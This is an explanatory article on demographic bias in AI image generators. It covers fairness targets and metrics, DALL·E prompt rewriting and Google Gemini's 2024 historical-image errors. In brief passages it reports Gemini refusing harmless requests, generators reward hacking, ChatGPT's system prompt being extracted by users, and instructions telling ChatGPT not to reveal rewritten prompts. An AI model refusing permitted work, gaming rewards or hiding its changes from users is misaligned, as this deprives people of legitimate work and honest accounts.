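# Fair representation in AI image generators, and whether alignment methods for language models carry over to them

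## How image models are trained and what fair representation could mean

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and the image tool inside ChatGPT. Someone who types "a doctor" hasn't specified sex, age or skin color, but a lifelike image of a doctor has to show all three. Researchers call such a prompt underspecified. The model's training, or an instruction the developer has added, determines the missing details. Over thousands of images, these details tend to follow the same patterns, with men shown with machinery, women with children, and light-skinned people in prestigious jobs. Developers have tried to change this, mostly with methods they first built for language models, the systems behind chatbots. How well those methods carry over depends on how image models generate pictures and on what one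 considers a fair set of pictures.

### From prompt to image

The prompt first goes through a text encoder, a network that turns words into a list of numbers that represent their meaning. Developers often use an existing encoder, such as CLIP or T5, without changing it. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) note in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of the field, that a skew can enter at this point. If the encoder associates "doctor" mainly with men, the encoded prompt is already skewed toward men when image generation begins.

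The next part is the generator, which in many systems is a diffusion model. Developers train it by adding random noise to real captioned pictures, a little at a time, until only static remains, and a network learns to undo each step. To make a new picture, the system starts from static and applies the network repeatedly, with the encoded prompt guiding each step. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account for newcomers. Stable Diffusion runs this process on a compressed version of the picture and expands it at the end, which saves computing. Smith and colleagues suspect that the compression discards details that were rare in the training pictures, including some skin tones and facial structures.

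Other generators are autoregressive. They build an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces before it, much as a chatbot writes a reply word by word. The generator OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025 works this way. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), it is part of the same model that handles the conversation, so the distinction between language models and image models is less clear than it was.

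Filters check both the requests sent to an image generator and the pictures it produces. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a language model that checks each request against company policy before anything else happens, and a separate monitor that inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. Because such filters judge one picture at a time, they work for gore or nudity but do little about demographic skew. A single picture of a white male doctor breaks no rule, and the skew shows only when many pictures of doctors look the same.

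### Who appears by default

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measured these defaults in five openly available models, two from the Flux family and three from Stable Diffusion's third generation. The researchers assembled 3,217 prompts meant to leave gender open, such as "A person is mowing the lawn", covering 1,405 everyday activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. They varied the opening words ("a friend", "a colleague") and generated 200 images per prompt from each model. One program found the people in the resulting 3,217,000 images, and a separate model labeled each person female, male or unclear. The researchers then dropped every image that showed nobody, nobody of recognizable gender, or men and women together, which left 2,293,295 images.

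The models depicted men by default. Women made up about 96 percent of the images for nursing jobs and 88 percent for baby care, but 24 percent for general money-related activities, 8 percent for car maintenance and 1 percent for construction jobs. Household chores were also split by gender, with women in 68 percent of the images for laundry and 5 percent of those for outside work. Larger models did not do noticeably better than smaller ones.

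The team could compare the pictures with the actual US workforce for 365 of the occupations. Men are the majority in 187 of these, and Flux made that majority larger in 161. Women are the majority in the other 178, where Flux enlarged the majority in 108 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium shrank it in 105. These counts ignore the size of the change, so an occupation that moves from 97 to 100 percent male counts the same as one that moves from 55 to 100. Dentists are among the exceptions. About 40 percent of US dentists are women, but three of the five models drew mostly women.

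A gap between generated pictures and the actual workforce could come from the training pictures, but models can evidently also exaggerate the skew they learn from. Smith and colleagues cite a 2024 measurement by Seshadri and colleagues in which women were about 25 percent of the engineers in the training set and about 10 percent of those in the output. Girrbach and colleagues mention evidence that the wording of researchers' prompts may account for some of this difference.

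Harm done by how a group is depicted or left out is usually called representational harm, as distinct from the denial of a job, loan or service. Counting how often each group appears in images detects only part of this harm. A model could draw exactly half its doctors as women and still produce the failures described in Smith and colleagues' survey. One model answered "a person stealing" with dark-skinned faces, and others turned "boy feeding woman" into a woman feeding a boy. The survey also describes a system that refused a request for a photo of a person with bipolar disorder, citing a possible breach of its content policy.

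### The methods that came from language models

Supervised fine-tuning means further training on selected examples of good output, such as answers for a chatbot or pictures for an image model. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), on an image model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a preference for pictures that are clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic. Choosing pictures for these qualities may well make the model more likely to generate people who resemble those in the pictures, even though nobody intends to select by demographic group.

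Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons instead of examples. People look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. In the classic version, developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores outputs as a stand-in for human judgment. They then adjust the generator to earn higher scores while keeping it close to the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the generator directly on the pairs. In language models, DPO matches the older method with less complexity, according to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026), and a variant called Diffusion-DPO adapts it to diffusion models.

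In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a reward model or a rule scores it, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The version that recurs in work on image models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several images for the same prompt and scores each relative to the rest of the group. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) treats DPO and GRPO as members of one family, with DPO learning from a fixed set of comparisons and GRPO from images the model generates during training.

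All of this changes the model itself, but system prompts and filters do not. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer gives a language model and that users normally never see. If a language model processes the user's request before it reaches the image generator, the developer can use these instructions to have it rewrite "a doctor" into something longer and more specific.

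### Five answers to one prompt

None of these methods settles what the doctors should look like. One answer is to match real-world statistics, so if 40 percent of American dentists are women, about 40 percent of the pictured ones should be too. Smith and colleagues call this proportional representation and list several studies that use it, including Naik and Nushi (2023), in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce figures. Pictures that follow the statistics at least don't mislead anyone about who does which job. But shares differ from country to country, and most prompts, such as a request for smiling people, describe groups that nobody has counted. Some existing statistics are also unsuitable. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, refuse to use US arrest records for "a person suspected of a crime", since such records also reflect how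 the police work. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, offer a method that can target any population, and they name the choice of population as a main difficulty.

Giving each group an equal share of the images removes the need to find demographic statistics. Smith and colleagues find this target in work by Hall, Zhang and Kim and their respective co-authors, and Jung and colleagues suggest that one might want it for pictures of chief executives. The argument for equal shares is strongest where past exclusion still shapes the workforce, because images that match the current workforce reproduce the effects of that exclusion. The difficulty is deciding which groups to equalize. An even split by gender is easy if one accepts two genders for the purpose, but lists of races vary, and combining attributes quickly multiplies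 the number of groups. Jung and colleagues mention a scheme of 27 attributes that yields over seven billion groups. Smith and colleagues complain that automated audits often adopt equal shares without good justification.

Equality also gives silly results when the prompt specifies a particular time or event. Jung and colleagues cite German soldiers of 1943, whom Google's Gemini drew as racially diverse in early 2024, and players at the 2022 men's World Cup, where a fair measure should not penalize a model for showing no women. On this view, the right mix is whatever fits the time and place. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) compares generated images of people in historical events with the real participants. Two earlier methods of prompting for diversity increased the divergence from the true make-up by 182 percent on average and cut factual accuracy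 by 11 percent. OpenAI takes a similar view of place, and eventually aims to fit images to the user's location when the prompt is underspecified. Context determines who should appear in a picture of the Founding Fathers, but for "a doctor" someone must first decide which context counts, which again means choosing a population.

Nizam and Davis propose letting the user declare a target, such as equal shares, a country's statistics or a mix of the user's own. A language model then writes a separate prompt for each group, and the generator makes images in those proportions. They tested the system on 30 occupations with a six-step scale of skin tones. In images of high-status jobs, the share with the second-lightest tone fell from 69 to 27 percent when the target was equal shares. Others can inspect and dispute a declared target, unlike most defaults. Nizam and Davis concede that someone could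 just as easily declare an exclusionary target. Most people who want a picture of a doctor will also not declare a target, so the developer still needs a default. Their system defaults to equal shares when statistics are missing.

The last answer is to add no demographic correction. Among institutions, the US government comes closest to this position. President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the faults to be kept out of federal purchases. Its best argument is that candor requires developers not to build ideological judgments into a product unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. The order also demands historical accuracy, so it doesn't fully fit the position. Its binding rules cover language models that federal agencies buy. For other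 kinds of model, the White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) leaves the decision to each agency, although Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reported more firmly that agencies should use the guidance for image tools too.

Even a model left alone reflects its developers' choices, because they filter the training images and then fine-tune on visually appealing ones. Girrbach and colleagues found that for most male-majority jobs, the generated images show a higher share of men than the actual workforce, so the default output is not accurate either.

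Any of these targets also needs a tolerance. Smith and colleagues distinguish studies that name an ideal and measure the distance to it from studies that set an acceptable distance, and they find few of the second kind. Without a tolerance, a developer can keep reporting improvement without ever passing or failing.

### Putting a number on balance

A common measure of spread is normalized entropy. It runs from 0, when every image falls in one category, to 1, when all categories are equally common. With k categories and shares p₁ to pₖ, the formula is

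H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

Suppose a set of 100 pictures has 79 of men and 21 of women. With logarithms to base 2, the divisor is 1, the men contribute 0.27 and the women 0.47, so the total is about 0.74. The score falls slowly near an even split. A 60:40 split still scores 0.97, while a 90:10 split scores 0.47.

Entropy depends on which pictures are pooled. If a model draws every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman, a pool with equal numbers of each has an entropy of 1, the maximum, while each prompt on its own has an entropy of 0. Something like this probably explains a puzzling row in OpenAI's 2025 addendum, where prompts for single individuals gave 79 percent men and 21 percent women but an entropy of 0.27, lower than that split would give if all the images were pooled. OpenAI seems to have computed the entropy of each prompt and averaged the results.

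Entropy also has equal shares as its built-in target, so a faithful set of pictures of the Founding Fathers, all men, scores 0. Swapping men for women in the example above doesn't change the score. Jung and colleagues' measure takes the largest gap between the pictures and a chosen reference population, which makes the target explicit. The 79:21 split is off by 29 points when compared with equal shares, and by 9 when compared with a workforce that is 70 percent male.

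Both measures require the faces to be labeled first. A generated face has no actual identity for a label to match, so the label records only how the face looks to the person or program assigning it. For gender, these labels can be quite dependable. The model that Girrbach and colleagues used agreed with human labelers on 228 of 229 pictures from a separate collection. This supports claims about how viewers would perceive the generated faces, but much less about people outside the male and female categories. When the team offered "nonbinary" as an option, the labeling model applied it to 332 of 5,675,715 detected figures, but this count can't show whether the generators never draw such people or the labeler fails to recognize them.

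Race is harder to measure, and Nizam and Davis decline to infer it from pictures because racial categories are social, vary with context and do not follow reliably from appearance. They measure skin tone instead, which is visible, though lighting and artistic style can distort the measurement. As a result, when a user asks their system to match the racial make-up of the US workforce, they can show that skin tones in the pictures changed, but not that the pictures match that make-up.

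### Three meanings of "transfer"

The training procedure used to align language models also works on image models. Qwen-Image went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on a fairly large scale, then a smaller round of GRPO, and *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes the same sequence for another image model. Lamba and colleagues note that each kind of generator needs its own mathematics. A diffusion model produces an image over many steps but is rewarded only at the end, so training has to work out which steps contributed to the reward. These procedures mostly improve looks and faithfulness to the prompt, which can be judged from a single image. Balanced representation can only be judged across a set of images, and an ordinary reward model scores each image separately.

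The behavior a language model learns in training may carry over to the images it helps to make. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports a test using prompts designed to produce forbidden images. Before any blocking, 22.0 percent of the images generated in standard mode broke the rules, compared with 6.7 percent in "thinking" mode, where a reasoning model works on the request first. OpenAI credits training that teaches the reasoning model to turn a harmful request into a safe one. The result may not apply to fair representation, because the test concerned content banned by a written policy, and there is no comparable rule for who should appear as a doctor.

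A better score may not mean less harm. Lamba and colleagues describe reward hacking, in which a generator exploits quirks of the reward model and gets higher scores for pictures that are no better. Even when the pictures do improve, finding out whether they reduce harm takes evidence from people. A developer could raise the entropy of its pictures of doctors from 0.2 to 0.9 and still not know whether anyone who saw them came to think differently about doctors, or whether anyone in the groups concerned was better served.

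## DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3: adding people's race and gender to the prompt

In April 2022 OpenAI gave a limited number of testers access to DALL·E 2, a diffusion model whose default images were skewed from the start. Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* reported that in examples OpenAI itself published, "CEO" produced only white-looking men in business suits and "nurse" produced women. OpenAI described two corrections that year. One fixed a skew that its own safety filters had introduced into the training data. The other added words for race and gender to people's prompts, an approach that much of the later work followed.

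### What filtering did to the training data

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. Before training, it used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures, and it set the classifiers to err on the side of removing too much. They removed about 5 percent of the data, most of it harmless, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*.

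To check that the filters worked, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The second copy produced less explicit content, but it was also more skewed, which OpenAI had not expected. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy drew more men than women, and the second drew men almost exclusively. OpenAI suspected that the original pictures showed women in sexualized contexts more often, and that the classifiers might themselves be biased. Either would make the filters discard more pictures of women than of men. A count of caption words confirmed that they had, as filtering cut the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and that of "man" by 6 percent.

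To remedy this, OpenAI gave some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Its example starts with equal numbers of cat and dog pictures. If a filter removes half the cat pictures and three quarters of the dog pictures, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Giving each remaining dog picture double weight restores the balance.

For the real data, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full set or the filtered one, so nobody had to list the affected categories by hand. If the classifier estimates a probability p that a picture came from the full set, the picture gets a weight of p/(1 − p), so a picture with p = 0.8 counts four times. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak, because a stronger one might have learned the filters' exact decisions instead of finding the broad kinds of picture that the filters had made rarer.

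After reweighting, "woman" was about 1 percent less frequent than in the full data and "man" about 1 percent more frequent. (One sentence in OpenAI's post attaches these figures to the wrong words. The post's earlier figures support the reading given here, as does The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*.)

The goal of reweighting was to match the unfiltered data, including any bias it already had. At best, reweighting changes the images for the prompt "a ceo" from almost all men back to mostly men. OpenAI acknowledged this and treated the biases of the original data as outside the scope of the work.

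### A sign that spells

On July 18, 2022, OpenAI announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that the model would now produce images of people that "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". OpenAI would apply a new technique "at the system level" whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter". The post did not explain the technique. Two days later, OpenAI repeated the goal in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), while inviting a million people from the waiting list to a version with paid credits.

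OpenAI's only evidence of success was an internal evaluation in which users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI didn't report how many users, prompts or images the evaluation included, or how often users said this before the change. If the figure is a ratio of two percentages, the starting level was at most about 8 percent, since 12 times anything higher would exceed 100. The rise could have been from 2 to 24 percent, or from 8 to 96. The question put to users also didn't match the goal, because people can see that a set of faces is varied, but few could tell whether it resembles the world's population.

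Users worked out the method the same day. Offert and Phan (2022), in *A Sign That Spells*, recount how Andy Baio, a Twitter user, gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". Some of the resulting pictures showed people holding signs that read "woman", "Africa", "black", "Asian" or "female". The obvious explanation is that OpenAI's system had added these words to the end of the prompt, completing the phrase. The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* showed similar pictures from "person holding a sign that says". Such words appeared only occasionally, which suggests that the system altered only some prompts. In September 2022 OpenAI confirmed to The Verge that it inserted such phrases when a prompt didn't specify gender or race. The sign test could not reveal the full list of words or how often the system used each.

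When someone types "a photo of a firefighter", the system checks that the prompt describes a person and leaves race or gender open, then adds a word such as "woman". DALL·E 2 then works as usual, in the two stages that *A Friendly Face* (2023) describes. One network turns the text into a list of numbers representing a picture that would fit it, and a second generates an image from those numbers. Both networks learned what tends to appear in pictures captioned with the word "woman", so adding the word changes the result without changing either network.

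Others could build a rule like OpenAI's without OpenAI publishing it. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) describes a version for Stable Diffusion XL in which the language model GPT-4 checks each prompt for a profession, a nationality or race, and a gender, then inserts a randomly chosen race or gender where the user gave none.

Suppose a model draws women in 10 percent of its pictures of firefighters. The system adds "woman" to 40 percent of requests, adds "man" to another 40 percent and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model always follows the added word, women appear in 42 percent of the pictures, with 40 points coming from the requests that had "woman" added and 2 from the unchanged requests. Because the word is chosen outside the image model, the developer can set the mix almost at will. If the developer turns this step off, the share returns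 to 10 percent.

Adding words to a prompt also corrects only what those words mention. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) compared DALL·E's pictures of "a family in California" with those of "a family in Kenya", and the Kenyan ones included signs of poverty. In the same paper, when DALL·E drew a woman in a room full of people, no one around her was visibly disabled unless the prompt called her disabled, and then several people in the room used wheelchairs. Randomly assigning race and gender would not fix either pattern.

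### ChatGPT as the writer of prompts

OpenAI released DALL·E 3 in October 2023 as part of ChatGPT, and the language model GPT-4 now wrote the prompts. It expanded vague requests into detailed descriptions, mainly to get better pictures. This step also let OpenAI specify what people looked like.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that in an early trial the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI then tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that its rewritten prompts described more varied people. It calls this "grounding", which means adding enough detail that the image model has less to fill in from its own associations. The system card shows pictures for the prompt "a portrait of a veterinarian" before and after the change.

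Another example shows why describing only one person in a scene may not be enough. A prompt asked for a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist and described only the man's ethnicity. The violinist tended to look Asian too when the prompt called him Asian, but not when it called him African.

OpenAI is fairly open in the card about what can go wrong. Adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park changed the park as well as the man. Rewriting also added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a request for tiny potato kings in a potato palace. OpenAI concedes that rewriting can alter a prompt's meaning, carry biases of its own and go against what the user wanted, and that the resulting mix may not match "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". The company has quietly retreated from its stated aim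 in 2022, which was to reflect the world's population.

OpenAI scored several versions of the rewriting step against its own idea of correct behavior, checking whether the rewritten prompts specified race and gender where they should and how those choices were distributed. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The untuned instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Passing the prompt through a second language model raised the tuned score to 75.3 with GPT-4, and to 77.1 with a specially trained GPT-3.5. Citing speed, performance and the user's experience, OpenAI launched with the tuned instructions alone, which achieved about a fifth of the largest improvement it measured.

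Users soon obtained what appears to be the text of those instructions by asking ChatGPT for it. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* printed the text, noting that ChatGPT was unlikely to have invented it because different accounts received identical copies, but that OpenAI had not confirmed it. Under these instructions, ChatGPT should state each person's descent and gender "using direct terms". People in a given occupation should not all be of one gender or race. ChatGPT should use "diverse" only for groups of more than three, and should not change fictional characters' origins. By default, it should also write four different descriptions per request, which helps with balance because it can deliberately vary the people across them.

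In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024 and found that ChatGPT did not always add diversity to the prompts it rewrote. It changed "a group of rich people" to "a diverse group", though slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed any diversity. It made no such addition to "rich people" in the typical case they quote. For "a successful person", all 20 rewritten prompts left out ethnicity, gender and age, and the image model defaulted to a young white man in all 20 pictures. OpenAI may have changed the instructions by then, so ChatGPT may not have been breaking them.

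Even when a prompt includes race and gender terms, the image model can misapply them. *DebiasPI* (2025) tested DALL·E 3 with prompts that listed races, or both races and genders. In 93 of 200 cases, the model drew two panels, one showing a person before career success and one after. The person's skin tone differed between the panels in 14 of those images, always changing from darker to lighter.

### Asking five models for diversity

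A prompt can also ask the image model for diversity, instead of specifying a race and gender for each picture. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* with five models and five occupations: chief executive, nurse, software engineer, teacher and athlete. The neutral prompts were like "A CEO in an office". The other version also asked for one person per picture, a realistic style, no stereotypes, and a mix of genders and ethnicities "across the batch". They generated 10 images for each combination of model, occupation and prompt, about 500 in all. Human annotators labeled perceived gender and race, and the analysis of race kept only the images labeled Asian, Black or white.

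The table averages the published figures over the five occupations. The middle column shows how far each occupation was, on average, from an even split of men and women. In each cell, the first number is for the neutral prompt and the second for the request for diversity.

| Model | Women (%) | Distance from an even gender split (points) | White (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 64 → 72 | 22 → 30 | 4 → 16 |
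| Imagen 4 (Google) | 58 → 84 | 32 → 38 | 66 → 8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57 → 60 | 31 → 30 | 76 → 42 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 40 → 78 | 50 → 36 | 66 → 0 |
| Grok-2 Image | 40 → 82 | 50 → 48 | 68 → 8 |

The request led every model to draw a larger share of women, but only Stable Diffusion XL Turbo got much closer to gender balance. DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4 ended up further from it. Grok-2 drew all chief executives and software engineers as men before the request and as women after it. It drew all nurses and teachers as women both before and after. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo drew no white people in any occupation after the request, and its images of nurses went from all white to all Black.

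Elsewhere the request had very little effect. DALL·E 3's athletes kept the same racial mix, and the share of women among its nurses went from 30 to 29 percent. FLUX's nurses remained all female and mostly white. The best result was probably for FLUX's software engineers. The share of women among them rose from zero to 43 percent, and their racial mix went from 70 percent white to an even three-way split.

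Ten images per combination is a small sample, and percentages such as 29 and 43 suggest that some combinations had only seven. Even a model that picked gender by coin toss would produce eight or more images of one gender in about 11 percent of sets of ten, and its sets would be 12 percentage points away from an even split on average. Raza and colleagues ran no significance tests and call the study a pilot. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the swings from 0 to 100 percent are too large to be chance.

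The wording of the request probably explains much of the overshoot. It specifies diversity "across the batch", but the sample code in the paper requests one picture at a time. A model generating a single picture of a chief executive has no batch to balance, so it can only give that one person traits it associates with "diversity". If it makes the same choice ten times, the result is ten women. Random insertion avoids this because something outside the image model makes a new choice for each picture.

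The team used DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's service with default settings, so OpenAI's own prompt rewriting may have shaped the "neutral" pictures too. That could be why those pictures included so few white people to begin with.

### Whether to change the user's prompt

A developer can start adding words to prompts without retraining anything, adjust the method in a day and drop it if it goes wrong. Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, told The Daily Beast that OpenAI's 2022 fix was "a band-aid", since the bias was still inside the system. Fiesler also called it "better than nothing", because the output is what people see.

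Offert and Phan are much harsher. They argue that OpenAI changed users' prompts instead of fixing the model, and that this correction, which came with the commercial launch, served business more than justice. The timing suggests a commercial motive, but it doesn't show that the pictures were worse as a result. They are right about the mechanism, though, and the 20 young white men that Baum and Villasenor report show what can result. Leaving the model uncorrected is tolerable only as long as the prompt changes are applied reliably.

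In the thread *DALLE* on OpenAI's forum, one user objected to the company changing prompts without consent, particularly when people choose their words carefully to get a precise result. Keeping the changes secret makes this worse, because someone who gets an odd picture can't tell whether the image model failed to follow the prompt or the company rewrote it. The unconfirmed DALL·E 3 instructions tell ChatGPT to summarize its prompts for the user, but also never to list or refer to them.

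Still, this is an objection to hiding the change more than to making it. A retrained model also contains choices that its users never agreed to, and they can't read those choices the way they could read a prompt. Showing users the final prompt and letting them edit it would address most of the objection with almost no effort. OpenAI expected to help users customize how ChatGPT worked with DALL·E 3.

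Disclosure doesn't help a language model recognize which prompts really leave race and gender open. ChatGPT's mistake with the potato kings was harmless, but Google's Gemini made the same kind of mistake a few months later with German soldiers of 1943.

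## Google Gemini's inaccurate historical images, February 2024

At the start of February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot, formerly called Bard. Gemini handled the conversation, and a text-to-image model, Imagen 2, generated the images. Within three weeks, Google had stopped Gemini from generating images of people because it was depicting soldiers of Nazi Germany as Black and Asian and refusing requests for images of white people. Seventeen months later, President Trump cited images like these in an executive order on the AI that the US government buys.

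### Three weeks in February

The complaints began with ordinary prompts. Robertson reports in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* that a former Google employee posted the images Gemini produced when asked for a Swedish woman and an American woman. Almost everyone in them seemed to be a person of color. Right-wing accounts took up the criticism, requested images of historical groups such as the Founding Fathers, and posted results in which few people looked white. Some alleged a conspiracy.

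On February 21, Robertson and colleagues at The Verge tried several of the prompts themselves.

| Request | What Gemini did |
|---|---|
| A German soldier from 1943 | Refused on a desktop computer; gave a colleague what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman |
| A US senator from the 1800s | Offered "diverse" senators, apparently three women of color and an Asian American man |
| The Founding Fathers | Drew groups of almost exclusively white men |
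| An American president from the 1800s | Refused |
| Vikings | Refused one reporter, but not another |
| An American woman | Drew a set that included two white-looking women |

These trials confirm that the errors happened, but not how often. Critics posted the pictures that supported their point, so their posts don't show the frequency either. The Founding Fathers in Robertson's images were nearly all white, unlike those in the earlier posts, so either the output varied between requests or Google had already begun to change the system.

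That afternoon Google admitted to "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions", but defended showing a wide range of people as generally a good thing. By the next day, February 22, it had paused images of people, according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024). Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published a longer explanation on February 23. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then wrote to staff that some responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". His letter leaked, and Fortune (2024) quoted it on February 28.

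Images of people returned about six months later. In August 2024 Google announced a newer model, Imagen 3, for all users, but Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again* reported that only paying, English-speaking subscribers would get pictures of people at first. In *New in Gemini*, Google ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, and very gory, violent or sexual scenes. None of these limits concerned race or history. Google also mentioned better evaluation sets and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) but gave no results, so readers could not tell from the announcement whether the February faults were gone.

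### What Google explained and what outsiders inferred

Raghavan (2024) writes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google wanted to serve users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may well want to see a range of people, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. The goal, at least as Google stated it afterwards, therefore included an exception for specific requests, which Gemini failed to apply.

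Raghavan named two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which explains the images of soldiers and senators. Gemini had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and refused harmless prompts that it misclassified as sensitive, which explains the missing images of presidents and Vikings.

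Raghavan didn't explain how the model became more cautious "over time" when the product was only three weeks old. Google may have kept tightening the system after launch. Some of the refusals in The Verge's tests may have resulted from an emergency block, since Gemini's images of German soldiers were in the news by then.

According to *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024), an opinion column in The New York Times, Gemini refused requests for groups specified as white but not for groups of other races. General caution also doesn't explain this difference, because a system that was cautious about race in general would refuse both. Presumably something in Gemini's training or instructions made it treat requests for white people as more suspect. Raghavan wrote only that Google did not want Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

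Google was also vague about the mechanism. "Tuned" could mean further training of the chatbot, further training of Imagen 2, or a new set of instructions. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reported that Gemini was rewriting users' prompts to make the pictures more diverse, as ChatGPT did for DALL·E 3, and attributed the refusals to this too. Robertson's test offers some circumstantial support, because Gemini's caption described the senators as "diverse", a word the user hadn't typed. But a chatbot trained to favor diversity could write the same caption without rewriting the prompt. Prompt rewriting is a likely explanation, though Raghavan's post doesn't mention it.

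### One rule for doctors and soldiers

OpenAI's 2022 rule for adding race and gender to prompts would apply to both "a doctor" and "a German soldier in 1943", since neither phrase mentions race. But doctors come from every group, while the German army of 1943 consisted overwhelmingly of white men. A system can make this distinction only if it applies historical knowledge before generating the image.

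A simple list of exceptions would solve little of the problem. For example, a rule that turned off the variety for prompts containing a past date would miss "the Founding Fathers" and "Vikings". Historical groups could also be mixed in some ways and uniform in others. Two Black men, Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, served in the US Senate in the 1870s, but no woman served until 1922. An accurate set of pictures of senators from the 1800s would therefore show only men, nearly all of them white and a very few Black.

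Robertson points out that with a present-day prompt such as "an American woman", the difficulty is representing a varied population in a small batch of portraits. If a group makes up 10 percent of a population and the model depicts four people chosen at random from it, the group will be missing from about 66 percent of batches. A user who sees one such batch can't tell whether the model is biased. A single batch without white women would also prove little.

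Errors about the past can also hurt the groups that fair representation is meant to help. Robertson argues that the images of diverse senators erase a real history of discrimination, because they show women of color in an institution that excluded them. Someone who learned about the period from such images would not understand why people had to campaign for voting rights.

### The measured cost of asking for diversity

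Yixin Wan and three colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, measured this conflict in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They tested DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 but couldn't include Gemini, because Google had disabled its ability to generate images of people.

Their 756 test cases each pair a historical event with a group of participants, and record which races or genders took part and which was the most common. Of these cases, 600 cover race and 156 cover gender. The language model GPT-4o proposed the events, then labeled the participants using passages from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 of the cases and judged about 93 percent of the labels correct.

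For every case, the team asked the image model to draw the faces of representative participants. They used a plain prompt and two versions with wording added from earlier research. One version added a request for people from diverse racial or gender groups, and the other added the idea that anyone can hold the role, whatever their gender, skin color or race. The program FairFace then found the faces in each picture and sorted them into seven racial or two gender categories.

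One of the accuracy scores checks whether each of seven categories is correctly present or absent. If all the real participants were white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian faces, two categories are wrongly present, so the picture scores five out of seven, or 71 percent.

With the plain prompt, DALL·E 3 averaged 64.9 percent accuracy for race. Accuracy fell to 56.6 percent when the prompt requested diverse groups and to 56.4 percent when it stated that anyone can hold the role, so the number of wrong categories per picture rose from about 2.5 to about 3. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, from 63.7 percent to 58.6 with the request and 60.8 with the statement. DALL·E 3's pictures contained on average 1.3 more racial groups than the real events with the plain prompt, and about two more than the real events with either addition.

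The results were already poor, and the additions made them worse. Part of the error before the additions may come from FairFace, which has to tell white, Latino and Middle Eastern faces apart in generated pictures. Each face it misreads can add a group that isn't there. OpenAI's prompt rewriting may again have affected the pictures DALL·E 3 made without the additions, but Stable Diffusion has no such step and did about equally badly.

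The study's race figures are safer to rely on than its gender figures or its average increase in divergence of 182 percent. That average matches the figures for DALL·E 3 alone, and combines an increase of about 57 percent for race with one of about 307 percent for gender, where the starting value was small. One set of gender scores is also identical for both image models to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

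Diversity increased in 54.7 percent of the race cases, but in roughly a third of those, accuracy didn't fall, presumably because some of the real events involved several groups.

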